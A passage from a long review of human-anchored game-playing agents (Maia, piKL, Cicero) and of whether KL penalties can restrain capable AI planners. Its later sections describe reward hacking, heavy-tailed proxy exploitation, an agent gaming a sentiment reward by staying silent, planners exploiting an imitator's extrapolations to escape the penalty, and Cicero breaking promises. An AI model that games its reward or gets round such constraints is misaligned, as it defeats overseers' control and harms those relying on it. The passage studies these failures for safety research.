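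The measure can rank a copy of the anchor above real people. Suppose people choose A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, but the imitation policy is overconfident and gives them probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. An agent that copies the policy has a divergence of zero, while an agent that matches the human frequencies has a divergence of about 0.105 and so appears less humanlike.

Jacob and colleagues avoided this problem in their accuracy figures by testing on human games that neither the agent nor its anchor had learned from. The driving studies similarly compared their agents' positions with those of recorded drivers. Such tests are still weak evidence about people outside the dataset, such as Hanabi experts who learned their conventions on other websites. A related concern is that an agent and a learned stand-in for a human partner can share mistakes if they learned from similar games.

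### Engines in the human data

Some of the "human" games in a dataset may not come from humans at all. When Carlson built MATILDA, he looked up the status of every account through the chess site Lichess. He found 1,127 accounts officially labeled as bots and 1,777 that the site had flagged for breaking its rules, which he describes as marked cheaters. Their share of the unfiltered data rose steeply with rating:

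| Rating | Share from bot or flagged accounts |
|---|---|
| 1000–2500 | Almost none |
| 2800–2899 | 12–42% |
| 2900–2999 | 59–77% |
| 3000 and above | 76–98% |

Carlson could verify as human only 154 of the 532 accounts above 3000 in the original data. He excluded the bot accounts and the flagged accounts from training and testing.

Without this filtering, the main result about search would be hard to interpret, because adding engine evaluations would improve predictions of "human" moves if an engine had chosen most of them. An imitation policy trained on the unfiltered games would also be a poor human anchor, since it would pull the agent toward engine play. The original Maia networks covered ratings from 1100 to 1999, where this problem is small. Account checks can't remove cheaters the site hasn't caught, so even the filtered data may contain some engine moves.

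### Predicting one person

Models of a whole population average over individual habits. According to Carlson's review of earlier work, training a Maia network further on one player's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only when at least 5,000 games were available. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games.

MATILDA represents each player's style with 32 numbers. For players rated above 2500, including these numbers improved negative log-likelihood by about 0.4% but left top-1 accuracy at 62.8%. Carlson concludes that style is mostly a preference among reasonable moves. If a player chooses the second most common move slightly more often than others do, the probabilities change but the most likely move stays the same.

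The benefit was larger for weaker players, at 1.4% for those rated 1000 to 1250 and 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. It was also concentrated in the opening, so the model may have partly learned each player's preferred openings. The same concern applies to *style identification*, where a program works out who played a set of games. An earlier system did this with high accuracy, but a program can recognize players by their openings without being able to reproduce how they think in unfamiliar positions.

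Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move accuracy is the wrong measure of style because it penalizes natural variation and doesn't measure consistency over many moves. For their models of 16 chess champions, they instead represent each move by the board before and after it, compress this to a point on a map, and divide the map into 225 cells. They then compare how often the model's and the champion's moves fall in each cell, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1.

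| Comparison with a champion's training games | Average divergence | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same champion's other games | 0.046 | – |
| Maia-2 | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 adapted to the champion | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| Adapted Maia-2 with search | 0.101 | 26.3% |

The measure distinguishes between players. Two sets of games by the same champion diverged by at most 0.069, while games by different champions diverged by at least 0.101. But the models do not yet imitate individual champions closely. On average, even the model with search diverged from the champion it imitated as much as the two most similar champions diverged from each other.

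The team worries that search improves the score merely by smoothing the distribution of moves. This is plausible because the versions without search always played their most likely move, which makes their play less varied than a person's. Sampling moves from the adapted Maia-2 without search would show whether variety alone improves the score. Different moves can also fall in the same cell, so a model can get a good style score while often choosing a different move from the champion. A stricter test would be to compare each model with all 16 champions and check whether it is closest to its own.

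### Seeming human to observers

In 1948, two years before he published the Turing test, Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a chess program could pass as a person, in which the judge played against the contestants. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) notes that he wanted the human contestant to be "a rather poor" player. Such a test measures whether people think an agent behaves like a person. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a chess program might have to make deliberate mistakes to pass, because playing too well would give it away.

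Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran an experiment of this kind. Each of 24 players played eight blitz games from balanced positions and tried to work out whether the opponent was a person or an engine. The opponent took about 10 seconds for every move, so its timing gave nothing away. Each kind of opponent played 48 games:

| Opponent | Games in which the player thought it was human |
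|---|---|
| Person | 34 (71%) |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 33 (69%) |
| Stockfish at a reduced level | 18 (38%) |
| Stockfish at full strength | 12 (25%) |

Maia did about as well as the person, but the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. If we treat the games as independent, the gap between two opponents has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Differences in skill are a more serious problem. The participants had an average rating of 1564, while the human opponent was rated 1136. Maia played at a similar level to that opponent, and both versions of Stockfish were stronger than the average participant. A participant could do well by assuming that weak opponents were human and strong ones were engines. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a test with evenly matched opponents. Strength was probably not the only clue, since the reduced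 version of Stockfish drew more comments about strange moves than the other opponents.

The results of detection tests also depend on what the judges expect. Some participants took simple mistakes as a sign of a person, and others as a sign of a weak engine. Stronger players seemed somewhat more likely to mistake Maia for a human, though the correlation was not statistically significant. Eisma and colleagues suggest that these players recognized humanlike moves but did not realize an engine could play them.

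In video games, researchers have tested whether people can recognize an agent by how it moves. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) showed people pairs of videos and asked which was more likely to show a human player. Milani, Juliani and colleagues later built an agent that judges could not distinguish from a person on video, although they could recognize the baseline agents (*Navigates Like Me*, 2023). Judges who watch a recording can't test an agent by doing something unexpected, and walking to a destination reveals little about strategy.

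Passing as human also depends on more than the choice of moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that some of Allie's opponents complained that it took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable. Those players knew that Allie was a program, unlike Cicero's opponents, who did not know an AI was playing. Visitors to the Maia project's website, Maia Chess, can play a game where they guess which player was the bot, and their guesses could provide much larger samples.

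### Negotiating like a person

An agent that talks can also be more or less humanlike in how it negotiates. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts.

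Li and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to label which tactics appeared in the messages. They first checked candidate judges against their own labels for 128 messages. Qwen3-8B, when given instructions and examples, matched their labels best, and the language models were more reliable than crowdworkers. The researchers then took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games on webDiplomacy and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies as one of the players. They compared how often people and models used each tactic, adjusting for the number of sentences.

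Magistral, the 24-billion-parameter model, was most like people. A version of Llama trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 was least like them, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models differed from people in their use of reassurance and personal thoughts. Their messages were also more assertive than people's, with less hedging, teasing and humor.

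Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which players gained supply centers. All three models moved closer to the human averages, particularly in rapport, compliments and apologies, and the one that started farthest away changed most. Differences in reassurance and personal thoughts remained, but part of the gap in personal thoughts may be measurement error, because the judges were least reliable at recognizing them.

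These averages don't show whether a model uses a tactic at the right moment. A model that apologizes as often as people do, but never after breaking a promise, would match the human average but still seem strange to play with. The human games used for comparison were also selective, because they came from a set chosen to include experienced and fairly successful players.

It is also unclear whether closing the remaining gaps would help a model win. All eight tactics were associated with gaining supply centers, but players who wrote more used more of every tactic. After Li and colleagues adjusted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still positively associated with gains, while reassurance and personal thoughts were negatively associated with them. Players may offer more reassurance when an alliance is in trouble, so this does not show that reassurance is harmful.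 The fine-tuned models did not play full games, and their negotiating partners were other language models.

### Being easy to work with

Scores with human partners measure cooperation more directly than the other tests do, but a capable agent can raise the score without being a good partner. Suppose one agent in Overcooked delivers nine soups but gets in the way of its human partner, who delivers three. Another agent delivers six and helps its partner deliver five. The first team scores higher, 12 soups to 11, although the second agent is easier to work with. Measuring what the human achieves, or asking people which agent they prefer, can reveal the difference. In one of the Overcooked studies, the agent with the highest score was not the one that people enjoyed most.

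Another possible measure is whether people want to play again. *Maia-2* (2024) reports an experiment on Lichess that randomly assigned people who challenged a bot to either Maia-2 or the original Maia. They asked for a rematch in 41.2% of games with Maia-2 and 40.3% with the original. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the difference is small, and people may want a rematch because they enjoyed the game, won easily or lost narrowly. Rematch rates also measure whether people like an agent as an opponent, which may not predict whether they would like it as an ally.

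### When the agent is stronger than everyone in the data

No human games show how a person would play at a superhuman level, and extending a model beyond its data is unreliable. Maia-3 accepts a player's rating as an input, but its training grouped all players above 2600 together. When Carlson raised the rating to 3200, the probability of the model's top move in one middlegame position fell from 65% to 27%, a change he says the training data could not justify.

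A superhuman agent could match most human moves. If a strong player makes two serious mistakes in 40 moves, an agent that corrects those two and copies the rest matches 95% of that player's moves. Someone who watched many of the agent's games might still be able to tell that it isn't human, because it would never make a serious mistake.

piKL offers a more precise definition: an agent is as humanlike as possible for its strength if no other policy with the same expected reward is closer to the anchor. When the rewards are known, piKL's best policy meets this condition at any λ. If another policy earned as much with a smaller KL divergence, it would have a higher penalized score, which contradicts the fact that piKL's policy has the highest. In the earlier example at λ = 0.1, the agent earned 0.252 at a divergence of 0.77, so any other policy that earns 0.252 must be farther from the anchor.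 This definition still measures distance from a model of people, so it is only as good as that model.

An agent of any strength can be tested for how easy it is to cooperate with, because its human partners don't have to play as well as it does. Researchers could, for example, ask the partners to predict the agent's next move. An agent could do well on this test while playing moves that its partners would never have found themselves.

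## Whether the results carry over from games to AI acting in the world

The case for using human anchors outside games rests on results from several games and a driving simulator. In chess and Go, search with a moderate penalty made an imitation policy much stronger and slightly better at predicting people. In no-press Diplomacy, a small penalty made search more humanlike without making it weaker. In the driving simulator, an anchor built from 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. Cornelisse and colleagues report that, among the same replayed human drivers, the anchored agents completed 96.8% of trips without crashing or leaving the road, compared with 96.7% for those without the anchor.

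If a planner can be strong while staying close to what people do, designers might be able to keep a far more capable planner within behavior that people understand. They wouldn't have to list every harmful action in advance, because people rarely take such actions and the anchor to human behavior would penalize them.

Developers of language models already use this idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's judgments of its answers. A KL penalty lowers the language model's score as it moves away from the original model, which learned largely from human text. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty has the same formula as piKL's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that all the leading language models of the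 time were trained with such a penalty.

The argument for transfer depends on six premises:

1. The agent itself stays close to people.
2. The reward is right, or the anchor makes up for its errors.
3. The human data covers the situations the agent will face.
4. What people do in those situations is acceptable.
5. Small departures in each action add up to a small departure in the outcome.
6. The penalty costs little even when the agent is much more capable than people.

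### How close the strongest agents stayed

Diplodocus chose nearly all its moves at λ = 0.0001, where the theoretical limit on its distance from the anchor is too loose to guarantee anything. In tree search, the penalty for departing from human play shrinks as the search gets longer, so a program with more computing time can also depart further from it.

Designers could respond by choosing a larger λ. Cicero's was 30 times as large, and penalties during training kept the Hanabi and driving agents measurably closer to people. But a larger λ can weaken an agent's play. In Diplomacy, the version of piKL-HedgeBot that matched the imitation policy's accuracy scored less than half as much as the strongest version. The evidence that anchored agents can be very strong comes mostly from different settings of λ than the evidence that they stay very close to people.

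### When the reward is wrong

A game's score is its true objective. If a Diplomacy agent finds an unexpected way to gain supply centers, it has played well. Games therefore can't show what happens when a planner finds a way to score points that its designers never meant to reward. Outside games, the reward is usually a *proxy*, an imperfect measure of what people want. An agent can raise the proxy without achieving the real goal, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

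The anchor gives no protection when it assigns a good output and a bad one the same probability. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses a formula to show that the odds between two such outputs depend only on their proxy scores. At λ = 0.05, a bad image that scores 0.2 higher on the proxy than a good one becomes 55 times as likely as the good one.

The best argument for the penalty is that it keeps the agent where the proxy reward is most accurate. A reward model learns from fairly ordinary outputs, so it scores those most accurately. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty became unnecessary with a pessimistic reward model, which is meant to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A penalty can therefore compensate for a faulty reward, but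 so can a more cautious reward model.

The driving studies also support this reply, since the anchor there seems to have supplied some of the goals that the reward left out.

### Why heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty

How well a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards under the anchor are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor.

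Their proof uses a policy that nearly always behaves like the anchor but occasionally does something with an enormous reward. Suppose the policy gets a reward above t with probability 10/t, which adds roughly 10 or more to its expected reward. The KL divergence, in nats, depends on how rare such rewards are under the anchor:

| Reward threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if the anchor exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the anchor exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
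|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its departures from the anchor rarer and more extreme until there is almost no penalty. The penalty stays near 10 nats with the light tail because extreme rewards are so improbable under the anchor.

If those extreme rewards are errors, the agent is no more useful than the anchor despite its high score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

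Diplomacy can't produce this failure, because its scores run from 0 to 1. The D/λ limit on piKL's distance from the anchor also holds only if the payoff range D is finite. With an unbounded, heavy-tailed reward, piKL's formula doesn't define a policy, because the sum Z that scales the probabilities is infinite for every λ.

Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues proved that if these errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the proxy's scores are perfectly accurate for very good and very bad outputs but have random errors for mediocre ones. These errors are as often too low as too high, yet almost all extremely high scores go to mediocre outputs.

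Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models on thousands of texts and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that one of the models would greatly overrate. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They therefore found no way to exploit the model with a small KL divergence, though a stronger search might find worse errors. Training may also fail to find catastrophic policies even where they exist.

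One remedy is to limit the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a reward between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a response is better than a reference response. This rules out unlimited gains, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a limit can introduce new errors. If designers cap a trading agent's gains and losses, it has no reason to stop a loss beyond the cap from becoming ruinous.

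Another remedy is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with *Rényi divergence*, which puts more weight on outputs that the agent produces far more often than the anchor does. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, KL falls toward zero, but the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 20.7. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits expected reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, but the class excludes power laws like 1/t³.

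They also ran an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of the proxy's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10. Under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising during training, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave steadier results.

However, all the penalties had the same weight, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL, so the Rényi penalties may have worked better partly because they were stronger. The experiment also used another model in place of human judgment. Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models often look light-tailed until someone alters their scores.

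### Situations the human data doesn't cover

An anchor is usually a model of human behavior, and it has to extrapolate to predict what people would do in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable planner can exploit those predictions.

An imitation policy is trained to give reasonable probability to the actions people take, but this training does not reliably rule out actions they would never take. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitation policy gives it a 1% probability because there was too little training data to push the probability lower. An agent that always takes this action has an infinite KL divergence from real human behavior, but a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitation policy.

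Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that people will go on behaving as they have so far. Another is that they will do so until a certain event happens for the first time, and will then maximize the agent's reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so the second has less weight only because its program is longer.

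Each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its weight, which adds about 0.69 nats to the penalty for following it. If describing a switch in behavior after some event takes 100 extra bits, the agent can wait for that event and then pursue the highest reward for as long as it runs, with a total penalty of at most about 69 nats. More human data barely helps, because there is always some fairly simple event that hasn't happened yet.

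A Rényi penalty wouldn't solve this problem. The imitator gives every sequence of reward-maximizing actions at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability the agent does, so Rényi divergence of any order is also at most 69 nats.

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in conversation with a simulated student. The language model Mixtral served as both the anchor and the student. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

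With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave its turns empty, and the student then did the same. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Starting the run of empty turns used most of the budget, but continuing it used little, because a language model that has just seen several empty turns assigns a high probability to another.

An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the anchor does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

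The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behavior being simple to describe, but silence in this task is simple to describe for other reasons. The resulting agent also taught badly without causing a disaster.

The best practical evidence that the results carry over comes from driving, where a little human data was enough because the agents had also practiced in many simulated scenes. But the test scenes came from the same collection of traffic recordings as the practice scenes, so the agents weren't tested in truly unfamiliar situations.

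Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor that has the agent ask a person for help when it is uncertain what the demonstrator would do. The anchor gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the demonstrator. If three plausible models give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the anchor gives it zero, and an agent with a finite KL budget can never take it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the chance that the agent asks for help. With high probability, this constrains the agent at least as tightly as an anchor to the real demonstrator would. But the exact method is impossible to compute in practice, and in 2024 finding a good approximation was an open problem.

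### Deceit and blunders in the human data

Human data includes people's mistakes and their misconduct. Search removes many of the mistakes because they lower the expected reward, but it can make deceit more common because deceit often raises the expected reward. Suppose people break a certain kind of promise 2% of the time, and breaking it raises the agent's expected reward by 0.1. At λ = 0.03, this multiplies the odds of breaking the promise by 28, so the agent breaks it 36% of the time.

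Cicero shows that this concern is realistic. Whether or not its broken promises count as deception, its human anchors did not make it reliable.

Designers can respond by choosing whose behavior to copy. Cohen and colleagues require only that demonstrators avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear, not that they be trustworthy in every way. Designers can also filter the data, as Cicero's team did when it left the most dishonest-looking turns out of the intent model's training. Filtering should work better for conspicuous acts, such as sabotage, than for misleading remarks that look like ordinary conversation.

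### How small departures add up

A blitz game of Diplomacy has about 16 turns of movement, but an agent outside games may take thousands of actions. Suppose that at each step people take a harmful action with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while the agent takes it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence per step is only 0.0036 nats. Over a long task, the difference becomes very large:

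| Steps | Chance that a person does it at least once | Chance that the agent does it at least once | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.0036 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% | 36 |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.00036 per step, so even a tiny gain in reward could make the extra risk worthwhile for the agent.

Designers can limit the total divergence instead, but the limit has to be extremely tight to stop rare events from becoming common. If people would cause some accident in one task out of a million, a limit of 1 nat still allows a policy that causes it in about 9.5% of tasks, and a limit of 0.1 nats allows about 1.2%.

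The average divergence per step can also be misleading. Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total divergence budget, which lowered the average per token. The agent with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as before, and the agent with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the total divergence.

Kwa and colleagues mention another proposal by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues to penalize differences in the situations an agent reaches rather than in its individual actions. This could penalize a series of ordinary steps that leads to a strange situation. But if the penalty is still a KL divergence, it can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

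Unlike some simpler measures, a KL penalty keeps an action impossible if the anchor gives it zero probability. *Total variation distance*, for example, measures how much probability the agent has moved from some outcomes to others. Cohen and colleagues show that if designers limit this distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the faulty reward, even when the anchor copies human behavior perfectly. A tight limit can therefore still let the agent do something people would never do.

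### The cost of the penalty above human level

In games, a planner can become very strong by choosing well among ordinary moves. SearchBot far outscored its imitation policy even when it considered only two likely actions. The same may be true elsewhere, since a computer program can be new and impressive even if every line is ordinary. A penalty for departing from human behavior may therefore leave an AI highly capable, but it also gives less protection, because a harmful plan can consist of ordinary steps too.

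Other good actions, like AlphaGo's move 37, are unlike anything people usually do. Always playing a move that people choose once in 10,000 times gives a divergence of 9.2 nats from human play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the move would have to raise the chance of winning by 92 percentage points at λ = 0.1 to be worth more than copying people. At λ = 0.001, a gain of 0.92 points would be enough, but the same gain would also justify an equally rare harmful action, because the penalty depends on how rarely people choose an action and not on whether it is harmful.

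Researchers who work on reward hacking acknowledge that anchoring an agent can limit its performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn. Cohen and colleagues say that keeping agents from radically inhuman behavior could limit superhuman intelligence, and that their own proposal aims for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". This may be a good trade, but the small loss of performance in Diplomacy is little guide to the loss in fields where the best methods could be much further from human practice.

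### Anchors for answering questions and following instructions

piKL has also improved language models' answers to questions. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, start from the fact that a language model may give one answer when asked a question and then reject that answer when asked to check it. They turn the two tasks into a game. A generator receives the instruction "correct" or "incorrect" at random and chooses an answer to match. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the instruction. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right.

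The game has many useless equilibria. For example, when asked where Barack Obama was born, the players could agree to use "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect and still earn full marks. A KL penalty therefore keeps each player close to the language model's initial judgments. These judgments help select a sensible convention, as a record of human play does in Diplomacy.

The effect on accuracy varied. The table compares the discriminator's final ranking of the answers with two simpler methods:

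| Test and model | Most probable answer | Best other method tested | piKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge), LLaMA-13B | 51.9% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), LLaMA-7B | 30.4% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| Helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH), LLaMA-13B | 60.2% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

Changing the two values of λ raised the last result to 70.6%, so the method can be sensitive to the strength of the anchor. In grade-school mathematics, the method did about as well as a majority vote among sampled answers. These tests show that piKL can make a model's answers more consistent and often more accurate. They involve no human partner and no long series of actions, so they provide little evidence about controlling a planner.

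Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a language model to build an anchor from written instructions in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. In Hanabi, one instruction was to play the cards whose color the partner points out, and another was to do the same for numbers. GPT-3.5 judged which actions fit the instruction, given the partner's last move. The agent then learned by self-play, with a bonus for actions that GPT-3.5 approved.

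The agents followed their instructions and scored almost as well with copies of themselves as an agent trained without an anchor (23.8 and 23.9 points, compared with 24.0). Ten people then played one game under each condition:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language anchor | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| Language anchor, instruction not shown to the person | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
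| Language anchor, instruction shown to the person | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

The anchor alone did not make the agent a better partner, but people did much better when they knew which convention the agent followed. Hu and Sadigh did not describe the unanchored agent's strategy to players, so part of the gain might come from the explanation rather than the anchor. The anchor is still useful because it made the strategy easy to explain in a few sentences.

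### Predicting people or limiting the agent

One interpretation of these results is that a human anchor is mainly a tool for predicting partners. The clearest recent example is a building assistant for the video game Minecraft, described in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). The assistant plays an *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI share a reward but only the person knows the goal. In this case the goal is to build one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, and the assistant has to infer which one from the person's actions.

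To train the assistant, the team needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models of them, including piKL in its tree-search form:

| Model of a person building alone | Cross-entropy on human actions | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| AlphaZero, without human data | 6.85 | 100% |
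| Real people | – | 80% |

The imitation model predicted individual actions slightly better, but its errors accumulated and it built too slowly. piKL predicted almost as well and worked at nearly a human pace, so the team used it as the assistant's training partner.

The assistant's own policy was not regularized toward human behavior. It learned to predict the person's goal and next actions, then searched for the most helpful action. Real people needed fewer building actions with its help than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. These results show that an agent can work well with people without acting as a person would in its place. They don't rule out imitation, since the imitator's low rating may be partly due to how few sessions it had to learn from.

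On this interpretation, Diplodocus's tiny λ is not a weakness, because the agent needs a good model of people but can itself take whatever actions work best with them. An agent that predicts people well can still be unsafe. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the assistant the same reward as the person, so it used its predictions to help. They note that when they rewarded it only for its own building actions, it could have an incentive to stop the person from building. Cicero predicted people well and used those predictions to maximize its own score, sometimes to other players' disadvantage.

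The other interpretation is that the anchor limits what the agent does. This is the one that matters for controlling very capable planners, and it requires a λ large enough to outweigh the reward. The driving and Hanabi experiments show that a penalty during training can preserve human habits that the reward doesn't include. In RLHF, a penalty can also protect against an ordinary faulty reward. But these agents worked on short tasks, in situations much like those in the human data. A planner that could cause serious harm might work for much longer, face unfamiliar situations and be better at finding errors in its reward, and a KL penalty offers the least protection under those conditions.
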